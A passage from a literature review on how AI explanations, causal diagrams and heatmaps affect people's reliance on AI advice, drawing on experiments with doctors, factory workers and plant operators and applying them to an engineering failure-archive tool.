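Morrison and colleagues varied whether the explanations were correct in a task where people identified birds from photographs. They explained the AI's answers in words or with example images. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, example images that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were particularly deceptive. Participants may have used the images to decide quickly whether to trust the AI instead of comparing them with the bird they were identifying. With an archive tool, an engineer might open the old report, see that it describes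 a leaking pump, and take this as confirmation of the suggested cause. However, the AI in this bird task was much better than many participants at identifying birds, so following it was a good strategy overall.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had GPT-4o write three or four sentences supporting each possible answer to a set of problems, including the wrong ones, so their simulated AI could give a reasonable-sounding argument even for wrong advice. They tested laypeople on science questions and medical doctors on diagnosing synthetic patients from a list of symptoms. Doctors who saw a supporting explanation with every diagnosis made less accurate decisions than those who saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. The result is tentative because each group had only 20 doctors, but it shows that professional training doesn't necessarily protect people from a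 bad argument. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that also included primary care physicians. In that study too, explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If an explanation persuades people because they read it before forming their own view, a simple remedy is to ask for their view first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which are meant to make people think before accepting advice. Others delayed the advice or required people to press a button to see it. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that deciding first reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation did. In an experiment with veterinary radiologists, those who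 decided first were also less likely to agree with the AI.

Spillner and colleagues then found the opposite. In their experiment, 298 people read the records of 15 university students and judged whether each student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 11 of the 15. Half the participants saw its advice at once, and the others had to decide before seeing it and could then change their answer. About half of each group also saw the three features that best supported the AI's prediction.

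People who decided before seeing the AI's advice accepted wrong advice significantly more often than people who saw it immediately (p = 0.001). They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. They showed no sign of rejecting more advice in general, and if anything agreed with the AI slightly more. The explanations had no detectable effect on over-reliance under either procedure.

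Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought hard about a case were more open to the AI's view. Alternatively, some may have chosen the wrong answer themselves before the AI confirmed it. Their measure of over-reliance includes such cases because it counts any final decision that matches wrong advice. An engineer who writes down "loose bolts" and then sees the tool suggest the same thing could easily take the agreement as independent support, even though both judgements may rest on the same symptoms.

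The result needs repeating, since all participants saw the same four wrong predictions and had nothing at stake. Still, a company can't assume that having users decide before they see the advice will reduce over-reliance. The result also complicates the studies by Schemmer and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Srinivasan and Thomason. They all ask for a first decision to measure who changes their mind, so the amount of reliance they observe may differ from reliance on a tool that shows its advice immediately.

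### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

People who distrust a tool tend to make different mistakes from people who trust it completely, so the same explanation may help one group and mislead the other. Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether a tool could adapt to this difference. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

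The doctors' reliance on the AI varied widely with their trust in it. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason then changed what people saw at moments of very low or very high trust.

| Change to the display | Trust level | Effect at those moments |
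|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | 0 to 4 | Under-reliance fell by 13–31%, and accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation, giving one or two reasons the AI might be wrong | 9 or 10 | Over-reliance fell by 10–23%, and accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| "The AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds before the advice | 0 to 4 | No clear improvement |
| Forced 10-second pause after the advice | 9 or 10 | Over-reliance fell and accuracy improved |

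The ranges in the first two rows cover three settings: science questions with an AI that reported its confidence accurately, science questions with an overconfident AI, and diagnosis. The researchers tested the pauses only on science questions. Both kinds of explanation reduced total reliance errors, so neither simply exchanged one error for the other. Using supporting explanations when trust was low and counter-explanations when trust was high worked better overall than using either alone.

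Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations increased under-reliance among distrustful people in one of the science settings. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that participants had seen too many misleading explanations by then and had stopped believing any of them. Constant counter-explanations helped less than occasional ones, and in the setting with the overconfident AI they worsened decisions when participants' trust was high.

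The gains at particular levels of trust are harder to interpret than an ordinary comparison between groups. The display can change how much people trust the AI, so the people with low trust in one group may differ from those with low trust in another. People shown supporting explanations also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, and the experiments did not test that wait separately at low trust.

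A more practical obstacle in a factory is that the tool needs a measure of how much the engineer trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason asked users how much they trusted the AI after every problem, which would soon annoy people at work. They also tried to infer trust from how people had used the AI, but the estimates were not accurate enough.

Trust is also less closely tied to behaviour than their figures might suggest. They report correlations of about 0.8 to 0.95 between trust and switching to the AI's answer, but they calculated these from averages at each trust level, which removes most of the variation between people and cases. Spillner and colleagues compared individuals, using a questionnaire at the end of their experiment, and found a correlation of only 0.25 between trust and agreement with the AI.

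Low trust may also be justified. If a tool searches an archive full of poorly diagnosed cases, an engineer is right to doubt it, and a display that presents stronger arguments whenever the engineer is doubtful could do damage. Counter-explanations look more promising for quality work, and they don't necessarily require measuring trust. A note such as "this cause is less likely if the torque log is normal" gives the engineer a condition to check, and the tool could reserve such notes for suggestions that are costly to get wrong.

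### Feedback and open-ended problems

Srinivasan and Thomason's participants learned the right answer within seconds, an advantage engineers rarely have. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that such quick feedback matters a great deal. They re-analysed 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected for a meta-analysis of how well people and AI perform together. The outcome was "synergy", meaning how much better or worse people and AI did together than the better of the two did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had found negative synergy on average, and explanations had not changed this.

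Berger and colleagues separated the studies that told participants the right answer after each case from those that did not. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, synergy was negative, at -0.31 (95% interval -0.48 to -0.11). When they had both, it was 0.30, but the interval (-0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. People may need to see how cases turn out before they can learn which explanations to believe.

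The figure of -0.31 means that people given advice and explanations did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. It does not mean that explanations made people do worse than they would have with advice alone. The comparison is also between different studies, only ten of which gave feedback, and none of the 74 varied feedback within an experiment, so some other difference between the studies could be responsible.

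If Berger and colleagues are right, this is a problem for industrial tools, because a quality engineer may wait weeks or months to find out whether a suggestion applied, and may have forgotten the details of the explanation by then. Feedback may also be misleading, for example if retightening the bolts slows the leak for a while. However, a typical participant in these studies made about 30 decisions in a single session with no practice, whereas an engineer may use a tool for years and discuss its failures with colleagues. We can't tell from the experiments how much of the missing feedback such experience replaces.

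Engineers' problems are also more open-ended. Participants in these experiments chose from a short list that always contained the right answer, and they usually had all the available facts on one screen. An engineer can open a log, cut up a gasket or call the coolant supplier, and an explanation may be useful mainly because it helps the engineer decide which to do first. Experiments that don't allow this could easily underestimate the value of a causal explanation. They could also underestimate its harm, since a participant who accepts a wrong answer moves on to the next case.

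The researchers also decide how often the advice is wrong. The AI was wrong in half of the hotel reviews and in about a quarter of the student records, so participants had good reason to keep checking. If an archive tool is right 95% of the time, users may lose the habit of checking, but an experiment with 30 cases would include only one or two errors to measure this with.

A company could address part of the feedback problem by having engineers practise on cases from closed 8D reports, with and without explanations. Earlier teams verified the causes in these reports, so the engineers could learn the answer after each case.

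## Experiments that gave people causal diagrams or causal reasoning

Most of the explanations behind Haag's average described how an AI reached its answer. A smaller group of experiments gave people information about the causes of the problem itself, which is much closer to showing an engineer a causal chain. In these experiments, correct causal information often led people to make worse decisions than they made without it.

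### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments. In the first, 1,718 people advised a student who wanted to avoid gaining weight at college. They could recommend a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends or watching less television. One group saw only the question. Another also read a short text about what affects body weight, and a third saw the same facts as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The researchers counted a healthy diet as the correct answer because it was the most direct cause of weight change.

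Without causal information, 88.8% of people chose the diet, compared with 82.7% of those given the text and 80.1% of those given the diagram. Both drops were statistically significant, but the difference between text and diagram was not. The weekend walk gained the most, rising from 9.1% to 14.5% with either format. Avoiding friends, which the diagram linked indirectly to weight, rose from 0.9% to 4.4% among people who saw the diagram. The causal information seems to have given people reasons to pick options they would otherwise have dismissed.

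The second experiment used a less familiar topic. Its 582 participants advised a man with type 2 diabetes who was about to meet his friends for burgers, and the best answer combined a chicken salad with a bike ride. Here a diagram raised accuracy from 69.9% to 86.6% among people who did not have diabetes. People with diabetes did worse with the diagram (five out of 10 were right) than without it (eight out of 13), but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

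In the third experiment, 887 people answered one of these two questions and rated their confidence. The accuracy results were much the same as before. On the weight question, the share of people who felt very confident fell from 82.6% without causal information to 69.5% with the diagram. On the diabetes question, among people without the disease, that share rose from 41.7% to 68.8%. Too few people with diabetes took part to analyze separately, so this experiment compares a familiar topic with an unfamiliar one rather than comparing people by experience.

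With the diagram, people were both less accurate and less confident on the weight question, as if it had made them doubt a sound judgement. If the diagram had simply persuaded them, they should have felt surer of their worse answers. However, unlike a tool's causal chain, the diagram did not support one particular answer.

The fourth experiment added questions about retirement savings and diabetes prevention, and about invented systems, such as which switches would speed up a conveyor belt. People answered about 80% of the questions about invented systems correctly, so they could evidently read causal information. On the retirement question, however, causal information lowered accuracy whether or not people had experience with such decisions. The table summarizes the main results.

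| Question and participants | Correct without causal information | Correct with a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding weight gain, experiment 1 | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding weight gain, experiment 3 | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Managing diabetes, people without it, experiment 2 | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Managing diabetes, people without it, experiment 3 | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Managing diabetes, people with it, experiment 2 | 61.5% (13 people) | 50.0% (10 people) |
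| Preventing diabetes, people without it, experiment 4 | 68.9% | 74.7% |
| Preventing diabetes, people with it, experiment 4 | 100% (7 people) | 33.3% (6 people) |
| Saving for retirement, experiment 4 | 70.3% | 58.0% (diagram or text) |

There is fairly strong evidence that causal information can do harm on familiar topics, but the evidence that it harms experienced people in particular comes from a few dozen people with diabetes. The drop in the last experiment was significant, but Zheng and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

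Two later experiments further suggest that personal experience is not the whole explanation. In *Tell me something I don't know*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2020) asked participants five questions about managing and preventing diabetes. People without the disease averaged 74.8% without a diagram and 60.1% with one, whereas Zheng and colleagues had found that diagrams helped such people. Among people with diabetes, the diagrams had no detectable effect.

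Differences between the diagrams may explain the conflict. Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept their first diabetes diagram simple and drew it for one question. Kleinberg and Marsh used two diagrams, each with up to six factors, for all five questions, so people had to work out which links mattered for each question.

### Combining a diagram with what people already know

Kleinberg and Marsh also tested whether people use a diagram better after examining their own knowledge. Before the questions, some participants wrote a step-by-step explanation of how people develop diabetes and how treatment controls it, a task that tends to show people they understand less than they thought (the illusion of explanatory depth). Among those without diabetes, the diagram then no longer reduced accuracy, but it did not improve it either (70.6% with a diagram, 71.2% without). In a second experiment, a quiz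 of 24 true-or-false questions had the same effect, whether or not people saw their scores.

Sieck and colleagues found that writing reasons made people worse at judging a match between two stories, which seems to conflict with this result. But their participants were justifying a particular match, while Kleinberg and Marsh's described how a disease works before they saw any options. A quality tool could prompt an engineer to describe how leaks at this joint can arise before it shows a suggestion, rather than to explain afterwards why they accepted it. Nobody has shown that this would work with engineers, and the explanation task made no detectable difference for people who had diabetes.

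In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people four questions about health and finance and had them describe their reasoning. Accuracy was 61.6% without causal information, 53.5% when it was given as text and 50.1% when it was given as a diagram.

People who saw no causal information more often mentioned their prior knowledge and experience. In that group, those who mentioned these or considered how feasible each option was tended to answer correctly. Among people who saw a diagram, none of these kinds of reasoning predicted a correct answer. People also considered things the diagrams did not cover. For example, one participant thought a healthy diet was the hardest option to keep up, while another thought it was one of the easier ones. A person who recommends exercise because diets rarely last isn't necessarily reasoning badly, even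 though the researchers counted that answer as wrong.

Participants also said how well the information matched their beliefs. Among those who read a text, people who reported a partial match were less accurate, and people who reported no match were more accurate. Among those who saw a diagram, the people who did best said they had relied on it alone because they knew little about the topic. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues suggest that it is difficult to reconcile information with beliefs it only partly fits. These are correlations from an exploratory study, and the researchers did not test whether people's beliefs were true. The idea is still relevant to an archive of failures, because an old case usually fits the new one only in part.

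### Short chains and extra links

*It's Complicated* (Kleinberg and Marsh, 2021) tested whether irrelevant links make a causal diagram less helpful. Each question depended on only a few links in a large diagram of influences on body weight. People who saw the whole diagram answered 68.1% of questions correctly, no better than people who saw no diagram (68.3%). People who saw only the links leading to the right answer scored 84.1%.

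A second experiment tested the whole diagram with the relevant links coloured orange. Accuracy was 75.7% with the colouring, 61.5% without it and 65.4% with no diagram. The advantage of the coloured diagram over no diagram fell just short of significance. Kleinberg and Marsh's 2023 work extended this research to other everyday decisions, such as buying a house. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues summarise it as showing that narrowly targeted information improved decisions and extra information made them worse. Highlighting the relevant path within a complex diagram worked about as well as showing that path alone.

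Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg (2023), in *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, varied the size of the diagram in smaller steps. Their 598 participants answered questions on eight everyday topics with diagrams of two to 11 factors. Accuracy was 76% with the smallest diagrams and 70% with the largest. The researchers describe this as a steady decline, but accuracy with five factors was also 76%, so the decline may start only above five factors. The causal chain for the old pump leak has only four factors. Everyone in the experiment saw a diagram, so the results can't show whether even the smallest diagrams were better than none.

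The short diagrams in these experiments amounted to a strong hint, because the researchers knew the right answer and kept only the links that led to it. A quality tool can only show the chain for the cause it has suggested. If a short chain makes a right answer easier to choose, it may do the same for a wrong one. Links that were irrelevant in these experiments might also be useful in a factory, if they remind the engineer that a new coolant can swell a gasket. It is therefore unclear from these experiments whether a quality tool should show only a short chain.

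A short chain can also change which part of the problem people act on. One of Kleinberg and Marsh's questions involved a chain from food advertisements through diet to body weight. Without a diagram, 96.4% of people recommended improving the diet, and only one person recommended skipping television commercials. When people saw just this chain, 54.5% recommended skipping commercials, compared with 12.1% of those who saw the large diagram.

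Kleinberg and Marsh see this as a possible drawback, because changing the direct cause is more likely to work when each link holds only some of the time. In root cause analysis, focusing on the start of the chain may be useful, because the team wants to prevent the failure from happening again. In the pump example, though, the start of the chain is low torque, which is the part that does not apply.

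### Causal reasoning in expert systems

None of the experiments on causal diagrams included a recommendation from a machine. Older research on expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules written down from specialists' knowledge, did. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated system that diagnosed auditing problems. They compared three types of explanation, which might look like this for the leaking pump:

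- *Trace*, the rules that the system used: "The report mentions coolant loss at the housing joint, so the rule for joint leaks applies."
- *Justification*, the causal reasoning behind a rule: "Low torque clamps the joint unevenly, which lets the gasket relax and leak."
- *Strategy*, the system's general approach: "Check for assembly faults before considering faults in the material."

Ye and Johnson found that explanations could make the advice more acceptable to auditors. Of the three types of explanation (trace, strategy and justification), justification changed the auditors' attitudes most. A justification is close to a causal chain, while a trace and a strategy are both forms of system rationale.

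However, Ye and Johnson measured acceptance of the advice, not the ability to reject bad advice, so their result fits both the view that explanations help users check advice and the view that explanations persuade users to accept it. They expected their findings to hold in other fields where decisions are important but hard to verify. A persuasive explanation is most dangerous under those same conditions. Similarly, an engineer can't readily verify a recommendation until someone opens the pump or finds the torque log.

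Users' ratings also can't establish whether explanations help people judge a recommendation. The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* found that including justifications improved even ratings of the system's ease of use, which they should not have affected. This suggests that people who like an explanation may rate everything else about the system more highly. The dissertation also found that having to press a single key to see an explanation could affect whether people looked at it, so a causal chain behind a button may have little effect.

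The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues measured how often participants overrode wrong advice, which Ye and Johnson's did not. Participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without written explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice also did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. The explanations described prices, not physical causes, so how often people override wrong advice when shown causal chains remains unknown.

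### Would engineers be harmed too?

Participants in the diagram experiments were mostly members of the public answering multiple-choice questions. "Experience" meant having diabetes or having made choices about a retirement plan, which is very different from having diagnosed pumps for ten years. In Zheng and colleagues' last experiment, people with experience rated their own knowledge more highly, but their ratings were unrelated to their scores on a finance test and slightly negatively related to their scores on a diabetes test. Engineers who have seen many of their suspicions confirmed or refuted should have a better idea of what they know.

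Real knowledge may not be enough to prevent the harm, though. People who scored higher on the finance test did better on the retirement question, but Zheng and colleagues found no sign that the effect of causal information depended on those scores. The test had only five questions, so it may have been too crude to identify people who knew enough to avoid the harm.

Engineers would also have less need to apply general facts to a specific case. Zheng and colleagues' participants had to apply general facts about diet or investment to a particular person, and the researchers think this step caused much of the difficulty. A causal chain from an 8D report names the bolts, the joint and the gasket involved. An FMEA table can list many causes for one failure, so it is closer to the large diagrams that gave people no benefit.

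Whether a causal chain helps probably also depends on the type of failure. Nearly nine in ten people answered the weight question correctly without help, so the causal information could do little to improve their decisions and could easily confuse them. An engineer dealing with a routine leak is in much the same position. An engineer facing an unfamiliar failure is more like a person without diabetes advising someone who has it, and could gain more from a causal chain.

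Causal information could also harm engineers' judgement more than it harmed the public's, because engineers may have detailed mental models of the machine. A simplified causal chain from another pump will match such a model in some places and not in others. Zheng and colleagues considered whether this kind of conflict explained their results, but did not favour the idea because knowledge, as measured by a test, did not seem to make people worse at using the information. The 2025 results on partial matches give the idea somewhat more support. For example, an engineer who rightly suspects the coolant could abandon that idea after seeing a plausible chain about bolt torque.

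However, losing confidence may do less harm in a factory than in the experiment, where participants had to choose one of the listed answers. An engineer who becomes less sure can run another test. The loss of confidence is useful if seeing the causal chain leads the engineer to postpone a repair and inspect the gasket.

A more serious gap is that the diagrams in these studies were meant to be correct and relevant, whereas an archive tool will sometimes show a causal chain that doesn't apply. Prior knowledge could then become an advantage, because an experienced engineer may notice that the chain doesn't fit, while new staff might have little to compare it with. In the diabetes experiments, people without the disease gained the most from a correct diagram, which also made them more confident. Zheng and colleagues thought people without experience might accept a diagram without questioning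 it. If that is why they gained, a wrong diagram could mislead them just as easily.

In the second experiment, a correct diagram improved these people's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. If a wrong diagram reduced it by twice as much, showing diagrams would improve average accuracy only if more than two-thirds of the diagrams applied to the case. The loss from a wrong diagram could be much smaller for an engineer who can look up the torque before deciding, which the participants in these experiments could not do.

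## Experiments with factory workers, plant operators and engineers

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland, looked for defects in photographs of their own printed circuit boards, with advice from an AI. Unlike most participants in the diagram experiments, these workers had special knowledge of the problem and something to inspect. The experiment is the best evidence so far that an explanation can help people in a factory reject wrong advice, although the explanation was a coloured picture, which is very different from a causal chain.

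### Heatmaps on circuit boards

Each worker had up to 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 boards, of which 28 had a defect such as a missing or wrong component. For each board, the AI computed a quality score from 0 to 100. Workers were told that a score below 90 meant a defect was more likely and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did. Senoner and colleagues randomly chose about half of the workers to also see a heatmap that coloured the areas where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

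The 56 participants were everyone available on one shift, including quality engineers and team leaders. Six ran out of time, and the researchers excluded two who had approved every board. The remaining 48 had worked for 13.8 years on average.

Because 172 of the 200 boards were good, someone who approved them all would be right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Approving every board scores 50% on this measure. Workers with heatmaps averaged 96.3% and workers without them 88.6%, a difference of 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). The average worker without heatmaps let through about five defective boards and rejected about eight good ones. With heatmaps, the average worker let through two defective boards and rejected one good one. Both groups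 took about five seconds per board.

This is a standardized mean difference of roughly 1, far above Haag's pooled average of 0.09. But most of the gain came from workers accepting correct advice. The AI alone reached 95.6%, so workers who saw only its score would have done better by always following it. They overruled 6.5% of the AI's correct predictions, while workers with heatmaps overruled 1.4%. The heatmaps prevented about ten of these mistaken overrulings per worker, but only about half an error per worker on boards where the AI was wrong.

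That half an error is small but important, because it shows that the heatmaps did not simply make workers more likely to accept the AI's predictions. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions and those without overruled 86.4%, a statistically significant difference. However, the AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, passing two defective ones and flagging three good ones. Workers could have found a different five much harder to check.

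Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers who had no relevant experience. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as in the factory. The benefit evidently didn't depend on knowing much about electronics, which makes sense if the heatmaps mainly showed people where to look.

If a capacitor is missing, the heatmap marks the empty space but doesn't show whether the assembly machine dropped the part or somebody loaded the wrong reel. An inspector can reject the board without knowing the cause, but an engineer who has to stop the fault from recurring still has to do nearly all of the root cause analysis. In an archive tool, the closest equivalent to the heatmap would be a pointer to evidence that shows whether the suggestion applies, such as the leaking pump's torque log. A causal chain can provide such a pointer, but it also explains how the failure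 happened, and the Siemens experiment did not test what that explanation adds.

### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

In a second experiment in the same paper, heatmaps improved accuracy but did not help people reject wrong advice. In an online task, 113 radiologists in the United States judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays, seven of which did show a lung lesion, showed one. All the radiologists saw an AI score, and some also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without (95% interval for the difference 1.1 to 8.3 points).

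Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone. The gain therefore came entirely from X-rays without lesions. The reported figures imply that radiologists without heatmaps wrongly flagged about 32% of these X-rays, compared with about 23% for radiologists with heatmaps. This is a benefit because a false alarm can send a healthy patient for a CT scan. However, the next table shows that the heatmaps barely improved radiologists' ability to tell right advice from wrong.

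| Task and display | Followed right predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 points |
| Circuit boards, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 points |
| Chest X-rays, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 points |
| Chest X-rays, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 points |

With heatmaps, factory workers followed more of the AI's right predictions and fewer of its wrong ones, while radiologists followed more of both. The radiologists overruled 50.8% of the wrong predictions when they saw heatmaps and 57.7% when they didn't. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for that drop, and the AI was again wrong about only five images, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Still, the radiology results resemble those of the used-car experiment, in which a richer display made people more willing to accept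 advice, whether it was right or wrong.

The likely reason for the difference is that a heatmap on a circuit board is easy to check. In the preprint by Senoner and colleagues, all the factory workers also saw a reference image of a faultless board, as is normal at Siemens. If the heatmap marks a connector, the worker can compare it with the same connector on the reference image and see at once whether anything is wrong. A radiologist looking at a marked shadow has no picture of how that patient's lung would look without a lesion. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the answer.

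The heatmaps also meant different things. On the boards, they described the product by marking deviations from a good one. On the X-rays, they gave a form of system rationale by marking the areas that most influenced the AI's prediction, whether or not those areas contained a lesion.

Neither explanation is certain, because the experiments differed in other ways. The AI was much weaker on X-rays, with a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, and the radiologists took part online instead of at work. Running the circuit-board task without the reference image would be a simple way to find out how much of the benefit depends on it, but nobody has done this.

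Two further details limit what a company can conclude from the Siemens result. In both experiments, 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion. Participants would normally see fewer, so they may have been unusually alert. Siemens also funded one of the researchers, though according to the paper, the funders had no control over the work.

The reference image shows what a good board looks like, so it differs from the old report in an archive tool, which describes a different pump whose failure had its own causes.

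### When the explanation points to the wrong place

A heatmap can mark the wrong area even when the AI's verdict is right, and the Siemens experiment did not measure how workers respond when this happens. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) deliberately misplaced some highlights. Their two laboratory experiments, each with 30 people from a university participant pool, simulated quality control in a chocolate factory. Each image showed a mould of 81 chocolate bars, at most one of which had a fault.

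Before each image, participants saw a message stating whether the AI had classified the chocolate as faulty. They then had five seconds to decide for themselves. In half of the experiment, a red box marked the supposed fault whenever the AI had reported one. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control when it was wrong. The table shows the results of the second experiment, which used only fractures, the kind of fault people found hardest to see.

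| Type of case | Share of cases | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present, AI reports it, box in the right place | 46.7% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault present, AI reports it, box in the wrong place | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault present, AI misses it, no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, AI reports one, box on an intact bar | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| No fault, AI reports none, no box | 23.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

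Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. The overall error rate fell from 24.3% to 12.5%, because correctly placed boxes outnumbered misplaced ones by almost five to one. The boxes may be worth using on that basis, but when the box was in the wrong place, people passed more than half of the faulty moulds.

The AI's verdict was right in those cases, so anyone who simply believed it would have made no mistake. Instead, many participants seem to have looked at the box, seen an intact bar and concluded that the whole mould was fine. Eye-tracking supports this account. With a misplaced box, participants looked at the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds and at the real fault in 53.6% of cases, compared with 2.6 seconds and 74.9% without a box. Participants varied a great deal, and only a few almost stopped searching.

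This problem differs from persuasion because people tested the explanation and correctly found it inadequate, but then rejected the advice too. An engineer makes the same mistake if, after ruling out overheating as the reason a gasket swelled, they also dismiss the swelling.

Boxes also made it quicker to deal with false alarms. When the AI reported a fault in a good mould, people with boxes decided in 3.1 seconds on average and people without them in 4.1, with no detectable loss of accuracy. Checking only the boxed bar led to the right answer here because these moulds had no fault anywhere else. But people couldn't tell from a box around an intact bar whether the AI had marked the wrong place in a faulty mould or wrongly reported a fault in a good one.

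In the first experiment, the faults were easier to see and the effects were smaller. Correctly placed boxes cut errors from 19.3% to 5.0%, and misplaced ones raised them from 17.2% to 27.4%. Both the help and the harm seem to grow with the difficulty of the task, which is awkward for quality departments because they would most like help with failures that nobody recognises.

Müller and colleagues relate their results to about 30 years of human-factors research on visual cues, such as arrows or frames that mark a suspected target. Studies of X-rays, airport luggage and military terrain have repeatedly found that people miss targets outside the marked area. In one mammography study, marks on healthy tissue in images that did contain cancer led readers to conclude that the patient was free of it. More reliable cues help more on average, but people rely on them more and so make more errors when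 the cues are wrong. More effective designs carry a similar risk. Compared with broken circles or bars, full circles around suspected tumours made people better at finding tumours inside the circles and worse at finding those outside.

Experience did not reliably protect people in this research. In another mammography study, cues helped weaker readers but made the best readers worse. If causal chains have the same effect, a display that helps new staff could harm the judgement of the most experienced engineers.

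The chocolate bar task was easier than an engineer's diagnosis in one respect, because the real fault was always somewhere on the screen and participants only had to keep looking. An engineer who has ruled out low torque may need to order a laboratory test to learn that the coolant has changed the gasket, and so could be more tempted to stop early. However, an engineer has more than the five seconds participants were given, and also has a customer waiting for an answer, whereas participants had nothing at stake.

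### Root causes in a simulated control room

Chemical plant operators have to diagnose a fault while it is developing, often with dozens of alarms on the screen. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 participants dealt with three faults in the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant, and some of them had a display that included the root cause. The faults were a failure of the pressure control in the methanol tank, a failure of the main nitrogen supply, and a cooling problem that set off a flood of alarms.

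All participants had a list of alarms and on-screen procedures for dealing with them. About half also had a suggestion box, which displayed three things:

- the root cause of the failure that the AI predicted, even before the alarm
- a shortened procedure for the current state of the plant
- an exact value for any control that the operator had to set by hand

Two programs produced this content. A probabilistic model, which the researchers built from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations, identified the failure and the relevant step of the procedure. A second, less transparent program, trained by trial and error on the simulator, calculated the exact control value. If that value fell outside the range the first model allowed, the operator saw only the range.

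People with the suggestion box reacted faster, set the controls closer to the written procedure, faced fewer alarms and reported a lighter workload. The groups hardly differed in whether the plant recovered or how serious the consequences were. The group without the box did better on overall performance, which Abbas and colleagues describe as how correctly people stabilised the system. During the flood of alarms, people with the box found it difficult to recover the plant and to follow the recommended values precisely.

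Questionnaires also indicated that people with the box had lower situational awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what was happening in the plant. The paper's abstract reports an increase instead, but its detailed results describe awareness as "effectively lower". All these comparisons use group averages without significance tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

People with the box opened fewer of the screens that show the plant's individual sections. Abbas and colleagues take this as a sign that the box made the task simpler. That may be right, since an operator who knows the root cause can go straight to the right valve. But people who have stopped checking would also open fewer screens. The lower awareness among people with the box fits this second explanation, and so does the eye-tracking, which showed them looking at the suggestions more than at the procedures.

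The experiment can't show which reading is right. The researchers treated the recommended control values as optimal and did not report testing the operators with a wrong root cause, so someone who followed the box blindly would have looked like a good operator. The box also combined a cause, a procedure and a number, so nobody can tell what effect the root cause had. To find out, researchers would have to give all operators the same recommended action, show the cause to only half of them, and make that cause wrong some of the time.

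In the group that had the box, some people followed only the suggestions, some used only the procedures, and some compared the two. Those who thought it important to validate the AI's suggestions opened more screens, and those who found the suggestions easier to understand had better situational awareness. These are correlations among about two dozen people, and the second may arise because good operators understood the suggestions better.

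Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on nuclear plants, with 32 graduate students whose background was similar to that of new operators. The support system identified which procedure for abnormal conditions fitted the situation, a task similar to deciding whether an old remedy applies. It cut errors and decision time by 25% each. But the experiment compared having the system with not having it, so it doesn't show whether explaining the advice adds to its value.

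Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used the same simulator to test simpler changes to what operators see. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, probably including the participants in the suggestion-box experiment. One group saw every alarm, while another had a system that filtered out the less important ones. During the flood of alarms, the group with filtering let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm less often (p = 0.034). In the two quieter scenarios, error rates did not detectably differ.

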